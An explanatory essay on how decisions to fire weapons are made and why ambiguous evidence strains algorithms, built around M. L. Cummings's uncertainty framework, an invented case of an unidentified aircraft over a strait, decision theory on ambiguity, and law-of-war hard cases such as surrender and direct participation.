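# Time pressure, ambiguity and the limits of algorithms in decisions to fire weapons

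## How a decision to fire a weapon is made

Weapons release is the decision and act of firing a weapon at a particular target. It is a safety-critical task because an error can kill or injure people. Armed forces divide the work between people and machines. Sensors collect evidence, computers combine it into a picture of the situation, and a person decides whether to shoot. M. L. Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (2017) that algorithms may fail at this task when the evidence is vague and ambiguous, and that letting a machine judge whether a specific target meets the criteria for weapons release was "still several years away". Her argument concerns one step in a longer process, much of which machines already carry out.

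### From the first echo to the result

In an invented case, a warship is patrolling a strait during a small war, and a civil air route still crosses the strait nearby. The ship's radar detects an aircraft 150 kilometres away that the crew cannot identify, flying towards the ship at 200 metres a second. It will be overhead in twelve and a half minutes. If it is a strike aircraft with missiles that reach 60 kilometres, it will be able to fire in seven and a half minutes.

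At the detection stage, the radar has supplied little more than an echo. A typical radar pulse lasts about a microsecond, in which time radio waves travel some 300 metres, and a pulse that long cannot pick out the details of something as small as an aeroplane. Conventional radars are therefore good at finding aircraft but poor at describing them, as *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* explained (Office of Technology Assessment, a research body of the US Congress, 1993). Fratricide here means killing one's own side by mistake. The ship's computer has to determine whether the echo comes from an object or from waves or weather. The ship also has a sensor that only receives signals. If the aircraft switches on its own radar, this receiver registers the signal and its direction, and software compares the signal with a library of known radars.

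The next step is tracking, in which a computer uses the positions given by successive echoes to calculate course and speed and, with a suitable radar, height. Joining the echoes into a single track is an inference, and it can be wrong. If a surveillance radar tracks an aircraft as it takes off from an enemy airfield, that is very strong evidence of the aircraft's allegiance. But the track may break if the aircraft then passes close to a friendly one or flies behind a mountain. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that when a distinct echo reappears, the radar cannot show whether it is from the aircraft that left the airfield.

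Identifying the object is the hard part of the decision. The US Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) divides identification into three levels: whether the object is friend, foe or neutral; what type of aircraft or vehicle it is; and what its operators intend to do.

The main tool for determining allegiance is identification friend or foe (IFF), an exchange of radio signals. An interrogator on the ship sends a query in the direction the radar is pointing, a transponder on the aircraft replies automatically, and the reply appears on the operator's screen with the radar echo. In the Mark XII system, which US forces used in the 1990s, the query goes out at 1.03 gigahertz and the reply comes back at 1.09. The ordinary reply has twelve time slots, each with or without a pulse, which allows 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096 different replies. Airliners use the same frequencies to give air traffic controllers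 their flight identity. Military transponders also have an encrypted mode, in which they ignore any query that lacks a valid code.

A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly. Silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because neutral aircraft without the equipment and friendly aircraft with failed transponders do not reply either. Some friendly pilots also stay silent on purpose. Experienced pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that over Vietnam they switched off their transponders on entering enemy airspace, for fear that replying to a query would give them away. Better encryption does not help to identify silent aircraft. *Navy marks friend, foe identification system milestone*, from the US Naval Air Systems Command, describes Mode 5, the newer military mode, as a cooperative system of interrogators and transponders, which means it can still recognise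 only aircraft that reply. In the strait, the aircraft answers neither the military query nor the civil one, but an airliner with a failed transponder would not answer them either.

Other methods work without the target's help. The spinning blades in a jet engine slightly shift the frequency of the radar echo in a pattern characteristic of that engine, which a computer can look up. This identifies only the engine, and different aircraft can use the same one, as the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport do. Even knowing the type of aircraft for certain may not settle whose it is. In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq flew some of the same French-made aircraft as France, which was fighting on the other side.

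No sensor measures intent, so people infer it from behaviour. A US Navy training text, *Detect to Engage Sequence for Fire Control*, works through an imaginary attack on a cruiser in which this is easy because every clue suggests hostile intent. The listening receiver matches the approaching aircraft's radar to a hostile state's attack aircraft that can carry anti-ship missiles. Near the edge of missile range, the radar changes from searching to tracking a single target, a sign of imminent launch, and the officer on watch concludes that the intent is hostile. The aircraft over the strait offers no such clues. Its radar, if it has one, is off, and its course would take it over the ship and on to a civil airport.

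An officer deciding whether to fire works under rules of engagement, which are directives from commanders that set out when forces may start or continue fighting and the limits on how they do it. For an unclear target, the important part of these rules is the default assumption about whether it is hostile. *Avoiding Fratricide* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1993) describes two opposite defaults. During hostilities, the US Navy assumed that an aircraft approaching a carrier was hostile unless it could show itself friendly or at least unthreatening, because a carrier is extremely valuable and a single attacker that gets through can do it great damage. Fighters defending a wide area assumed that an unknown aircraft might be friendly until they had positive evidence that it was not, because an intruder they let pass would meet another layer of defence later.

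Whether to fire depends on how likely an aircraft is to be hostile and how much harm each mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that the aircraft is hostile, *H* the harm of letting a hostile aircraft through, and *F* the harm of shooting down a harmless one. Firing does less expected harm than waiting when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *H*). If the two harms are equal, the threshold is one half. If losing the ship would be nine times as bad as destroying a harmless aircraft, the threshold falls to one in ten. Two competent officers with the same evidence can therefore rightly make opposite decisions if the harms they face differ. This simplified calculation assumes that a shot always hits and an attacker let through always does its damage, and real rules of engagement need not contain any such numbers.

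Under the law of armed conflict, an attacker must direct attacks only at lawful military targets (distinction), must not attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage (proportionality), and must take all feasible precautions to avoid or minimise such harm (precautions). A further rule applies when there is doubt about what a target is. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned from Arthur Holland Michel, holds that people must make these judgements and that a technical indicator cannot replace them.

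If the officer decides to fire, machines again do most of the work. In the Navy's training example, a computer has already calculated where the missile and aircraft should meet. The officer authorises release, and guidance commands keep the missile on course. Radar then tracks the aircraft as it falls into the sea, and the receiver that had picked up the aircraft's radar no longer detects it. These observations confirm that the missile hit the aircraft it was aimed at, but they don't show whether that was the right aircraft.

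That gap matters because weapons are now accurate enough that errors tend to come from misidentifying the target. Friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat in the Gulf War, or 24 per cent. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that this share looked high partly because few Americans died in all and partly because friendly fire had been undercounted in earlier wars. Its review of such incidents found that very few came from mechanical failure alone. In almost all of them, people had deliberately fired at something they had misidentified.

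### Automated and autonomous systems

Cummings distinguishes automated from autonomous systems by how they reason. An automated system follows fixed "if this, then that" rules and always gives the same output for the same input. An autonomous system uses probabilities to guess the best course of action from its sensor data, and may behave differently when given the same input twice. On the warship, software that raised an alarm for every aircraft within 100 kilometres that had not answered an IFF query would be automated. Software that compared an aircraft's height, speed and route with thousands of earlier flights, estimated the chance of an attack and chose a response would be autonomous.

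Cummings treats this as a spectrum. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2019 article for the magazine *Technology and Society*, she gave the example of Global Hawk, a large US surveillance drone that is highly automated but uses a low level of autonomy when it loses contact with its operators and has to land itself.

One half of her 2017 definition can also hold without the other. A trained neural network may express its answers as probabilities and still return the same answer every time it is given the same image. In the field, the images vary. For weapons release, the more useful part of the distinction is whether the designers specified in advance what should count as a threat or the system has to estimate it from inconclusive evidence.

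Cummings uses "autonomous" in one of several senses, and the differences cause confusion. Commonly, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Pentagon's definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), follows this usage, as does the Red Cross's. Neither definition depends on how the software reasons. Cummings describes the Patriot and Iron Dome missile defences as primarily automated because they work mainly by fixed rules. Under the Pentagon's definition, however, such a system would be autonomous if it were set to pick its targets and fire without a person's approval. One person may therefore say that autonomous weapons have existed for decades and another that they are years away, even though they agree about what existing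 weapons can do.

A decision-support system is software that presents information, ranks targets or proposes actions, while a person formally decides whether to fire. The Red Cross contrasts a system that classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle with one that gives 85 per cent confidence that it is a threatening enemy tank and recommends long-range artillery. A person decides in both cases, but has much less left to work out in the second. Holland Michel observed that the tools that recognise targets for a human decision-maker could perform the same function inside an autonomous weapon. The program that labels the aircraft over the strait "probably hostile" might be identical in both, with only the connection to the launcher differing.

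### What is left for the person

Suppose that program has labelled the aircraft hostile, and the officer on watch is busy with something else.

If a person must approve each attack, no missile leaves the ship without that approval. In the US drone missions that Cummings described in 2019, for example, a human guided the drone to the target, identified the target and approved the launch. If the person has only a veto, the missile launches unless they intervene in time. The Pentagon counts such a weapon as autonomous even though an operator can override it. If the person has no role after the weapon is activated, nothing they do from then on affects whether it fires.

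If the ship needs an officer's approval to fire, a slow or distracted officer spares the airliner but may lose the ship. The same lapse protects the ship but may destroy the airliner if the officer has only a veto. Choosing between the two arrangements is like choosing the default in the rules of engagement, except that the engineers or commanders who configure the system choose before anyone has seen the aircraft.

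When people play no part after a weapon is activated, they have to make all their judgements earlier, in deciding where and when to switch it on and what it may attack. How difficult this is depends on the target. A Tomahawk cruise missile can fly more than a thousand miles to a building that planners chose days or weeks before. Cummings called such missiles autonomous offensive weapons that already exist, though a missile that only flies to a target selected by a person would not meet the Pentagon's definition. A weapon left to guard the strait has no preselected target, so whoever activated it would have to anticipate cases such as an airliner with a dead transponder.

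## The argument that uncertainty defeats algorithms

Cummings doubts that a machine could deal properly with the aircraft over the strait, and her reasons apply to far more than weapons. She ranks tasks by how much uncertainty they involve, and argues that computers are strong at the least uncertain tasks and weak at the most uncertain. She set out the ranking for engineers in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (2014) and applied it to autonomous weapons in her 2017 paper.

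### Skills, rules, knowledge and expertise

The ranking extends the work of Jens Rasmussen, a researcher at a Danish atomic energy laboratory. According to the blog post *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026), he designed a control room for a nuclear reactor and studied how technicians find faults in electronic circuits. He wanted to understand how skilled operators work so that control panels could support them better. Rasmussen's *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge; Signals, Signs, and Symbols, and Other Distinctions* (1983) distinguishes three ways people control their actions.

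Skill-based behaviour is practised movement that needs no conscious control. Rule-based behaviour follows a stored procedure, as a cook follows a recipe. People use knowledge-based behaviour in unfamiliar situations, when no stored procedure fits. They have to set a goal, develop a plan and test whether it works, as Johnson explains in *Rasmussen*, a set of university notes.

Cummings placed the three kinds of behaviour on a scale of rising uncertainty and added a fourth level, expertise, above knowledge. She uses "uncertainty" to mean that people cannot determine a situation precisely, often because information is missing or degraded and many variables are unknown. Most of her examples come from flying.

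Keeping an aircraft at the right height, heading and speed is a skill. Student pilots learn to read the instruments, compare the readings with the intended values, and correct the difference. An autopilot does the same by calculation. If the aircraft should be at 3,000 metres and the altimeter reads 2,950, the autopilot raises the nose a little and measures again. Cummings notes that people take about half a second to react and find it hard to concentrate for more than 20 to 30 minutes, so the autopilot easily outperforms them. It can do so only because its sensors give reliable feedback. In 2014, surgeons still directly controlled surgical robots remotely because the robots' sensors were not reliable enough.

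Pilots respond to a fire warning light by following rules. They first stabilise the aircraft and then look up the procedure, because there are too many to memorise. A computer will carry out a procedure more consistently than any person, but someone or something must first pick the right one, and the same alarm can sound for different failures. People also pick wrongly, and Johnson lists misclassifying the situation, applying the wrong rule and misremembering the right one as typical human errors in rule-based tasks.

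Cummings's example of knowledge-based behaviour is the landing of US Airways Flight 1549 on the Hudson River in 2009. Birds had disabled both engines soon after take-off from New York, and the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, had to decide whether to try for a nearby airport or come down on the river. He quickly imagined what would happen with each option and chose the river. All 155 people on board survived. No autopilot of the time could have made that choice, but the aircraft's computers helped him carry it out by calculating the ideal gliding speed and adjusting the pitch, which pilots find difficult to maintain.

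*Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), also by Cummings, describes a machine that needed this kind of reasoning and lacked it. In 2023 the US Air Force lost an MQ-9 drone after a Russian jet flew very close to it, dumped fuel on it and damaged its propeller. The drone had no rules for protecting itself, and delays in the remote link prevented its human supervisors from stepping in.

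In Cummings's scheme, expertise comes from using knowledge under very different conditions. A pilot who has flown thousands of hours without encountering a fault is less of an expert than one who has dealt with many faults in the same number of hours. Experts rely on judgement and intuition to assess a situation quickly, without comparing every possible plan.

Cummings's main example of a task that needs expertise is weapons release. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States bombed an Iraqi plant that had an English sign outside calling it a baby milk factory. American officials said that the sign was a ruse and that the plant was a biological weapons facility, and people still dispute whether it was a legitimate target. A camera can read the sign, but the decision also depended on questions a camera cannot answer. Cummings points out that whoever decided had to consider whether the plant had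 ever made milk, weapons or both, whether Iraq could have converted it, and whether an English sign was a likely deception.

The four levels lead to different advice about what to automate:

| Level | Example | Cummings's advice to engineers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skills | Holding height, heading and speed | Automate, if the sensors are reliable |
| Rules | Following the procedure for a fire warning | Consider automating, if the rules are well established and tested |
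| Knowledge | Choosing the river over an airport | Use computers to organise, filter and combine information |
| Expertise | Deciding whether to release a weapon | Rely on people, with computers as teammates |

### How an autonomous system decides

In an autonomous system, as Cummings defines it, software uses sensor readings to build a representation of the surroundings, which she calls a world model. The system keeps updating this model with new readings and uses it to choose what to do.

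A drone flying to a fixed destination needs only a simple world model. Maps show the preferred routes, tall obstacles and no-fly zones, and radar shows which heights are clear. A driverless car needs a much richer model because it must track every nearby vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist and estimate where each will be in a few seconds. Working through all the possibilities would take too long, so the car acts on a best guess. Cummings concluded that an autonomous system depends above all on how accurate its world model is and how quickly it updates.

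Both limits apply in the strait. The unidentified aircraft flies at 200 metres a second, so it would move a kilometre between updates if the ship's computer updated the aircraft's position every five seconds. Software can estimate the position between updates by assuming that the aircraft keeps flying straight, but the estimate will be wrong if the aircraft turns.

Faithfulness is the harder problem. Suppose the world model records the aircraft's position, height, speed and failure to answer queries, and that an airliner with a dead transponder and an attacking bomber would both produce the same record, *m*. If the system fires with probability *f*(*m*), it is equally likely to fire on either aircraft, however it calculates *f*. The best it can do is to estimate what share of aircraft with this record are hostile and fire if that share exceeds the threshold *F*/(*F* + *H*) derived earlier.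 To distinguish the two aircraft, the system would need more information, such as a clearer sensor reading or the timetable of the civil air route, rather than a faster computer.

An officer who knew only what was in *m* would face the same limit, so Cummings's argument depends on people bringing something more to the decision. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021), she calls it top-down reasoning, which means using expectations and experience to fill in what the senses miss. A driver can infer where a lane marking runs under snow, or recognise a stop sign partly hidden by a branch. She argues that machine learning works only from the bottom up, by finding patterns in sensor data. Hand-written rules can be added, but in her view the combination would still not supply context or judgement.

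The timetable shows that engineers can give a machine some context, but only if they know beforehand that it might matter. Nobody can list everything that might matter in a war.

A system can also receive the right information and still form the wrong world model. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), Cummings's paper on military AI, describes an accident in San Francisco in 2023. A car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by the company Cruise. The Cruise car detected her and braked hard, but hit her, and she ended up underneath it, where it had no sensors. Its camera had detected her and its accelerometers had registered a collision just afterwards, but its world model no longer included a person, and it pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

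### The argument in seven steps

Cummings does not number the steps of her argument, but they can be set out like this:

1. An officer sometimes has only seconds or minutes to decide whether to fire, on evidence that fits more than one reading.
2. An algorithm can take into account only what its designers specified or its training data supplied.
3. The right decision in such cases often turns on other things.
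4. So an algorithm may find no acceptable answer.
5. Human experts often can find one.
6. Research on giving machines this ability is making slow progress.
7. So machines will not match expert judgement in such cases for many years.

The claim that an algorithm can consider only the variables its designers chose began as a claim about one type of software. In 2014 Cummings was writing about optimisation programs, such as route planners, which search for the best solution to a problem that engineers have defined. The claim is true of these programs. If nobody included enemy movements, a route planner may send a convoy down a road the enemy has just occupied.

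In 2017 Cummings extended the claim to algorithms that learn from data, writing that they "cannot generalize" and can consider only variables identified early in the design. That doesn't describe a neural network well. Its designers choose the type of input, but the network learns from examples which features of the input matter, and it can often classify an image it has never seen. In the same paper, she makes the more careful claim that nobody can guarantee that machine learning will detect a pattern it has never encountered, or one that differs slightly from those it has. This weaker claim is easier to defend, and it is enough to show that an algorithm may fail, but not how often.

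The stronger version of the argument still applies to much of what armed forces use. Cummings reported in February 2026 that the vast majority of AI in weapons systems followed rules written by people, though she also described significant efforts to add neural networks.

People may also fail to find an acceptable answer, so the possibility that an algorithm will fail is not by itself a reason to prefer people. That preference depends on the claim that experts often succeed where algorithms do not. Cummings accepts that this could change. In *Technology and Society* she described people as very prone to error when targets are moving and time is short. She wrote that armed forces would have an obligation to use autonomous systems if these ever proved better than people at such targeting.

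She infers from slow progress that machines will take a long time to catch up, which assumes that research will continue at roughly the pace it had when she wrote. Nothing else in her argument supports that assumption. Someone could accept everything she says about uncertainty and still expect machines to catch up soon.

### Static targets and moving ones

In 2017 Cummings accepted that an autonomous drone could probably hit a static target on a military installation, since many countries already had missiles that could. But she said that a drone hunting an individual could not confirm from live images both that it had found the right person and that its weapon would kill nobody else. She considered it "multiple orders of magnitude" harder to identify a particular truck carrying particular people than to tell a car from a bicycle at close range.

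Cummings gives the Tomahawk cruise missile as an example of what machines do well. It costs about a million dollars and can strike within metres of its aim point. It navigates by a digitised map of the scene, a form of computer vision that involves no machine learning and that she describes in *Technology and Society* as highly reliable. She considers the missile far more accurate at hitting a mapped building, bridge or road than a pilot, who may be tired, overloaded or shot down. But she adds that only a small percentage of targets are static, well mapped and within the rules of engagement.

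Even with precise guidance, someone has to choose the right target. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft dropped a satellite-guided bomb on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The Central Intelligence Agency had provided the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process did not catch the mistake. Cummings attributes the error to human target selection. The guidance could not have prevented it, because it was directing the bomb to the coordinates it had been given.

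Cummings says this engagement should have involved relatively little uncertainty because the intended target was static and known. That is true of guiding the bomb to a point on the ground. But the planners had to establish what stood at that point, and they got it wrong despite having far more time than a pilot in combat. The supposed baby milk factory was also static, but its location did not show what people did inside it, and Cummings uses it to illustrate the highest uncertainty of all.

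A moving target can also be unambiguous. A rocket falling towards a town moves fast, but its path may leave little doubt about what it is. Cummings notes that armed forces allow automated defences to launch against such threats because people often cannot respond in time. Her boundary between static and moving targets is therefore best read as a rough guide. Whether a target moves matters less than whether someone has already correctly established what it is and that attacking it is lawful, and whether both will still be true when the weapon arrives.

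The last condition can fail even for a building. A missile flying a thousand miles at 500 miles an hour takes two hours, and a bus full of civilians can park outside in that time. The planners' information about the target goes out of date, just as a machine's world model does. Cummings mentions that some weapons send back images until impact, so a pilot can redirect them if something looks wrong. The pilot then has to decide in the last moments of the attack, under severe time pressure.

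### Objections to the framework

Cummings's ranking has no units for uncertainty, so an engineer cannot use it to work out whether identifying the aircraft over the strait involves more uncertainty than landing on the Hudson. The argument could also be circular, because people may place a task near the top of the ranking on the grounds that computers do badly at it. The poor performance of computers near the top would then follow from how the tasks were ranked.

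Measuring unpredictability would not solve the problem. The next number on a fair roulette wheel is highly unpredictable, but a computer can calculate the value of any bet exactly because the odds are known, whereas nobody knows the odds over the strait. Cummings acknowledged in 2025 that uncertainty can come from random variation in the data or from the developer's lack of knowledge, and that the two can be hard to separate in a neural network. She did not use this distinction to create a scale for ranking tasks.

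The levels also blur into one another. In 2014 Cummings described them as a continuum without clear thresholds. Rasmussen had given a similar warning about his own categories. The online summary *Rasmussen (1983)* quotes him as saying that the boundary between skills and rules is "not quite distinct", and adds that it varies with training and attention. The level therefore depends partly on who is doing the task. A learner changes gear by remembering the steps, while an experienced driver does it without thinking.

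This causes trouble when Cummings applies the levels to machines, because tasks that are hard for people may be easy for computers, and vice versa. Holding the ideal gliding speed over the Hudson was routine for the aircraft's computers but would have been difficult for the pilots. People can easily follow a police officer's gestures when directing traffic, but in 2014 Cummings described this as extremely difficult for a driverless car. She attributed the difficulty to computer vision coping badly with uncertainty. She may well have been right, but this means that a task's level for humans is a poor guide to how well a machine will do it.

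The place of expertise at the top of the ranking is also open to question. According to the same summary, if people cannot explain in words how they do something, it must be a skill rather than a rule. Suppose an experienced officer senses something odd about a radar track but cannot say what. By that test, the officer is using a skill, which belongs at the bottom of the ranking, where Cummings thinks automation works best. If expert intuition consists largely of recognizing familiar patterns, it may be closer to what machines can learn than her ranking suggests.

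Better equipment can also move a decision down the ranking. In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen made it a basic goal of display design not to force people to reason at a higher level than the task demands. If every harmless aircraft always answered queries, any aircraft that stayed silent would be hostile, and a simple rule would be enough for the decision in the strait. Cummings's framework allows for this because it makes automation depend on the quality of the sensors. But this means machines could take over some decisions that now need expertise without becoming any better at reasoning.

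An older objection concerns the practice of dividing tasks between people and machines. In 1951 a US National Research Council committee, preparing for a national air traffic control system, listed what each does better. According to the list, named after the psychologist Paul Fitts, machines are faster, more consistent, and better at exact recall and fast deduction, while people are better at judgement, coping with variation, correcting errors and induction (drawing general rules from particular cases). Cummings's ranking keeps much of this division, and she still uses induction to explain why people do better under uncertainty.

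Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who study how people work with automation, criticised such lists in 2002 for treating people and machines as substitutes. In their view, the lists give engineers a possibly mistaken justification for replacing a person wherever a machine performs better. But automating one task changes the tasks that remain. Once an autopilot holds the aircraft steady, the pilot has to watch it for hours, which people do badly.

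Cummings replied that the lists appeal to engineers because engineers learn to make systems predictable, and most have little training in how people behave in complex systems, so they need a starting point for thinking about it. She proposed keeping Fitts's basic idea but using it to design collaboration. She meant her framework to prompt questions, such as whether a person could make up for a weak sensor without being overloaded, or whether a computer could reduce a person's uncertainty. She did not intend it to replace earlier approaches.

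Cummings offered two results in support. At a chess competition in 2005, two novices working with three computers beat both the chess computer Hydra and grandmasters who had one computer each. In an experiment in which one operator controlled several robots on a search task, results were up to 50 per cent better when the operator coached the automated system than when the system worked alone. Cummings conceded that chess arguably involves little uncertainty, so the search experiment is more relevant. It shows that a person can improve on a machine working alone, but it does not measure how much the machine improved the person's performance.

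Coaching also takes time. In 2026 Cummings wrote that weapons move too fast for people to oversee them meaningfully. If so, collaboration is most useful while people are planning an attack, and much less useful once a missile is in the air.

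## Ambiguity, and how it differs from noise, vagueness and novelty

A blurred picture and a dispute over the meaning of a treaty can both leave an officer uncertain, but a better camera helps only with the picture. Cummings calls both "uncertainty". For decisions to release weapons, it helps to distinguish ambiguity from noise, vagueness and novelty.

| Kind | Definition | What would remove it |
| --- | --- | --- |
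| Noise | A blurred signal from a sensor whose error rates someone has measured | More measurement |
| Ambiguity | The evidence fits several readings, and nobody knows the probabilities of those readings well | Better knowledge of the probabilities |
| Vagueness | A category has no sharp boundary, so some cases are neither clearly in nor clearly out | A decision about what the category means |
| Novelty | The situation is unlike those the system was designed for, trained on or tested in | New experience |

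Suppose testers have found that a thermal camera mistakes a lorry for a tank in one image out of twenty. This kind of error is noise. If the errors are independent, the camera will get three images in a row wrong in only one of every 8,000 sets of three. Often they aren't independent, because a lorry that looks like a tank from one angle will look like one in every image from that angle. An image from a different angle then helps more than another from the same one.

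The silent aircraft over the strait is a case of ambiguity. It could be a bomber or an airliner, and because the war has only just begun, nobody knows how often either flies there without answering.

Vagueness can remain when everyone agrees on the facts. A civilian who carries shells to a firing gun is taking a direct part in the fighting, and a worker in the shell factory is not. A driver who delivers shells to a depot 50 kilometres behind the front is somewhere in between. Film of the whole journey would not settle whether he is taking a direct part, because the meaning of "direct" is unclear.

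As an example of novelty, suppose farmers near a front line start bolting steel plates to their tractors as protection against mines. A classifier trained before then has no examples of such tractors in its training data and may label one an armoured vehicle. Engineers can collect new images and retrain it, but only after someone notices the problem. Enemies also create novelty on purpose, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns that such deception quickly makes training data obsolete.

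### Knight's risk and Ellsberg's urn

The American economist Frank Knight distinguished known from unknown odds in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He wanted to explain why firms make profits even when they compete. In one of his examples, a nearly constant share of a champagne maker's bottles burst, so the maker can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Knight used "risk" for cases like this, where people can work out the probability, either from equal chances, as with dice, or from a long record of similar cases. He reserved "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to belong to any such record. Nobody can insure against those, and he saw profit as the reward for facing them.

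An armourer who has test-fired 10,000 shells knows what share are duds, so the chance of a dud is a risk in Knight's sense, meaning that its probability is known. The officer over the strait has no comparable record of silent aircraft from which to estimate a probability.

Later theorists doubted that the distinction mattered for decisions. Someone with no record to go on can still bet, and their bets show which outcome they treat as more likely. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices obey certain axioms acts as if they had an exact probability for every event. If the officer's choices obey those axioms, the officer also acts as if they had a probability, whether or not there is a record to base it on.

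Daniel Ellsberg answered this in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), while he was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. He described an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. You draw one ball and can win $100.

Most people choose to bet on red rather than black. When the choice is between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", most choose "black or yellow". Let *r*, *b* and *y* be the probabilities of the three colours. The first choice implies that *r* > *b*. The second implies that *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, and therefore that *b* > *r*. No set of probabilities can satisfy both.

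Ellsberg had asked colleagues such questions informally, so his own evidence was weak, but many later experiments found the same pattern. Some of the people he asked, including Savage, kept to their choices after he had shown them the contradiction.

In both choices people prefer the bet with known odds, which are exactly one third for red and exactly two thirds for "black or yellow". Ellsberg used "ambiguity" to mean having little reliable information about the odds, as in the other bets. Ambiguity in this sense is separate from likelihood, since people can know the odds well or badly whether an event is probable or improbable.

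### Ranges of probability

One way to represent ambiguity is to replace a single probability with a range. The chance of drawing black is between 0 and 2/3, and the chance of "red or yellow" is between 1/3 and 1. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler worked out the theory of a cautious rule for judging each option by the least favourable probability in its range. Someone who follows this rule makes the same choices as most people. They choose red over black, because the least favourable probability is 1/3 for red and 0 for black. They choose "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", because it is 2/3 for the first and 1/3 for the second.

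Some people doubt that the choices are sensible. Nothing favours black over yellow, so one could give each a probability of one third and be indifferent between the bets. That is consistent, but it gives black the same probability as red even though the evidence behind them is very different. If someone drew ten balls, replacing each one, and eight were black, the estimate for black should rise a good deal, while the chance of red would still be one third.

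Ambiguity can arise even with a well-tested sensor. Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, gives a hypothetical example from the law of war in *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), written for the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy. In his example, a drone hunts armoured vehicles without further human action. In tests it recognises 99 per cent of them, but it also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle.

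Both error rates are known, so this looks like noise. But the chance that a vehicle the drone has picked out really is armoured also depends on what else is on the road. Suppose that every vehicle in the area is either armoured or a school bus, and that a share *q* are armoured. The chance is then

0.99*q* / (0.99*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*)).

This comes to 91 per cent if half the vehicles are armoured, and to 9 per cent if only one in a hundred is. A commander who knows only that *q* lies between 0.01 and 0.5 can say only that the chance is between 9 and 91 per cent.

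A second look from another angle, with independent errors, would narrow the range to between 50 and 99 per cent. More measurement can therefore reduce ambiguity as well as noise, but only if the possible targets look different to the sensor, which they do not in the strait.

Trumbull's remedies mostly change what the drone is likely to encounter. The commander could send it out at night, when school buses are usually parked and empty, and program it to stay at least 500 feet from any school. These measures don't improve the classifier, but they leave few buses for it to misidentify.

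A range of probabilities makes the decision harder only when the threshold for firing falls inside it. Caution about losing the ship then favors firing, while caution about killing passengers favors holding fire. If the whole range lies above or below the threshold, the officer can decide as if the probability were exact.

### Three hard cases

A drone's camera shows a man carrying a long object. The uncertainty about whether it is a rifle or a shovel is mostly due to noise, and a closer pass will probably settle it. Suppose it is a rifle and he is walking towards an insurgent camp. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, ask whether such a man belongs to the group or is armed only to protect himself in a lawless area. A sharper image would show the rifle more clearly, but it would help more to know how many local men carry one for protection, or to watch what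 he does when he reaches the camp.

Suppose he goes in, and weeks of surveillance show he is the group's cook. The facts are now clear, but lawyers disagree about what follows from them. In the ICRC's view, an attacker may target members of an armed group at any time only if they have a continuous combat function. Schmitt and Schauss think an attacker may target any member except medical and religious personnel. The two definitions may each be fairly sharp, so this dispute is not quite vagueness, but the remedy is still for someone to decide what the category means.

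The second case is a civilian who may be joining the fighting. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to cause enough harm, causes that harm directly, and has a "belligerent nexus", meaning that it is designed to help one side at the other's expense. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, argues that an observer can check harm and causation objectively, but that the nexus is difficult to identify because it depends on what the person seems to intend.

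Sometimes people's actions reveal their intentions. A man digging beside a road may be burying a bomb or clearing a drain, and filming him for long enough may show what he puts in the hole. In other cases, the intention doesn't become clear in time. If two men each steal an army lorry, one to sell it and the other to supply insurgents, they look the same from the air until they reach their destinations.

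Vestner expects that armed forces using AI will infer participation from patterns of movement and behaviour. He compares this to "signature strikes", in which attackers do not know who people are but target them because their activities fit a profile. Sensors can be used to check whether someone fits a profile, but a match does not establish what the person intends, because an innocent person may fit the profile perfectly.

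Lawyers also disagree about when direct participation in hostilities begins and ends, so even someone who knew all of a man's plans would not always know whether the man could lawfully be attacked on his way home.

The third case is a fighter who may be surrendering. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, protects someone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender" and who neither commits a hostile act nor tries to escape. A fighter can make this intention clear by laying down his weapon and raising his hands, a ship by lowering its flag, and an aircraft by waggling its wings. Critics of autonomous weapons often say that a machine would have to read the fighter's mind. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a December 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, replies that the law does not require this. It argues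 that machines can recognise such signals reliably and that some existing systems already do.

This is a good answer to the mind-reading objection, and it turns much of the problem into one of noise. It works less well for unclear signals. A wounded man may drop his rifle and raise only one arm. A better camera can show whether his other hand holds a grenade, but somebody still has to decide whether raising one arm expresses surrender clearly enough. A soldier trying to surrender to a drone may also invent a gesture that no designer has seen. The ICRC holds that autonomous weapons struggle to recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers.

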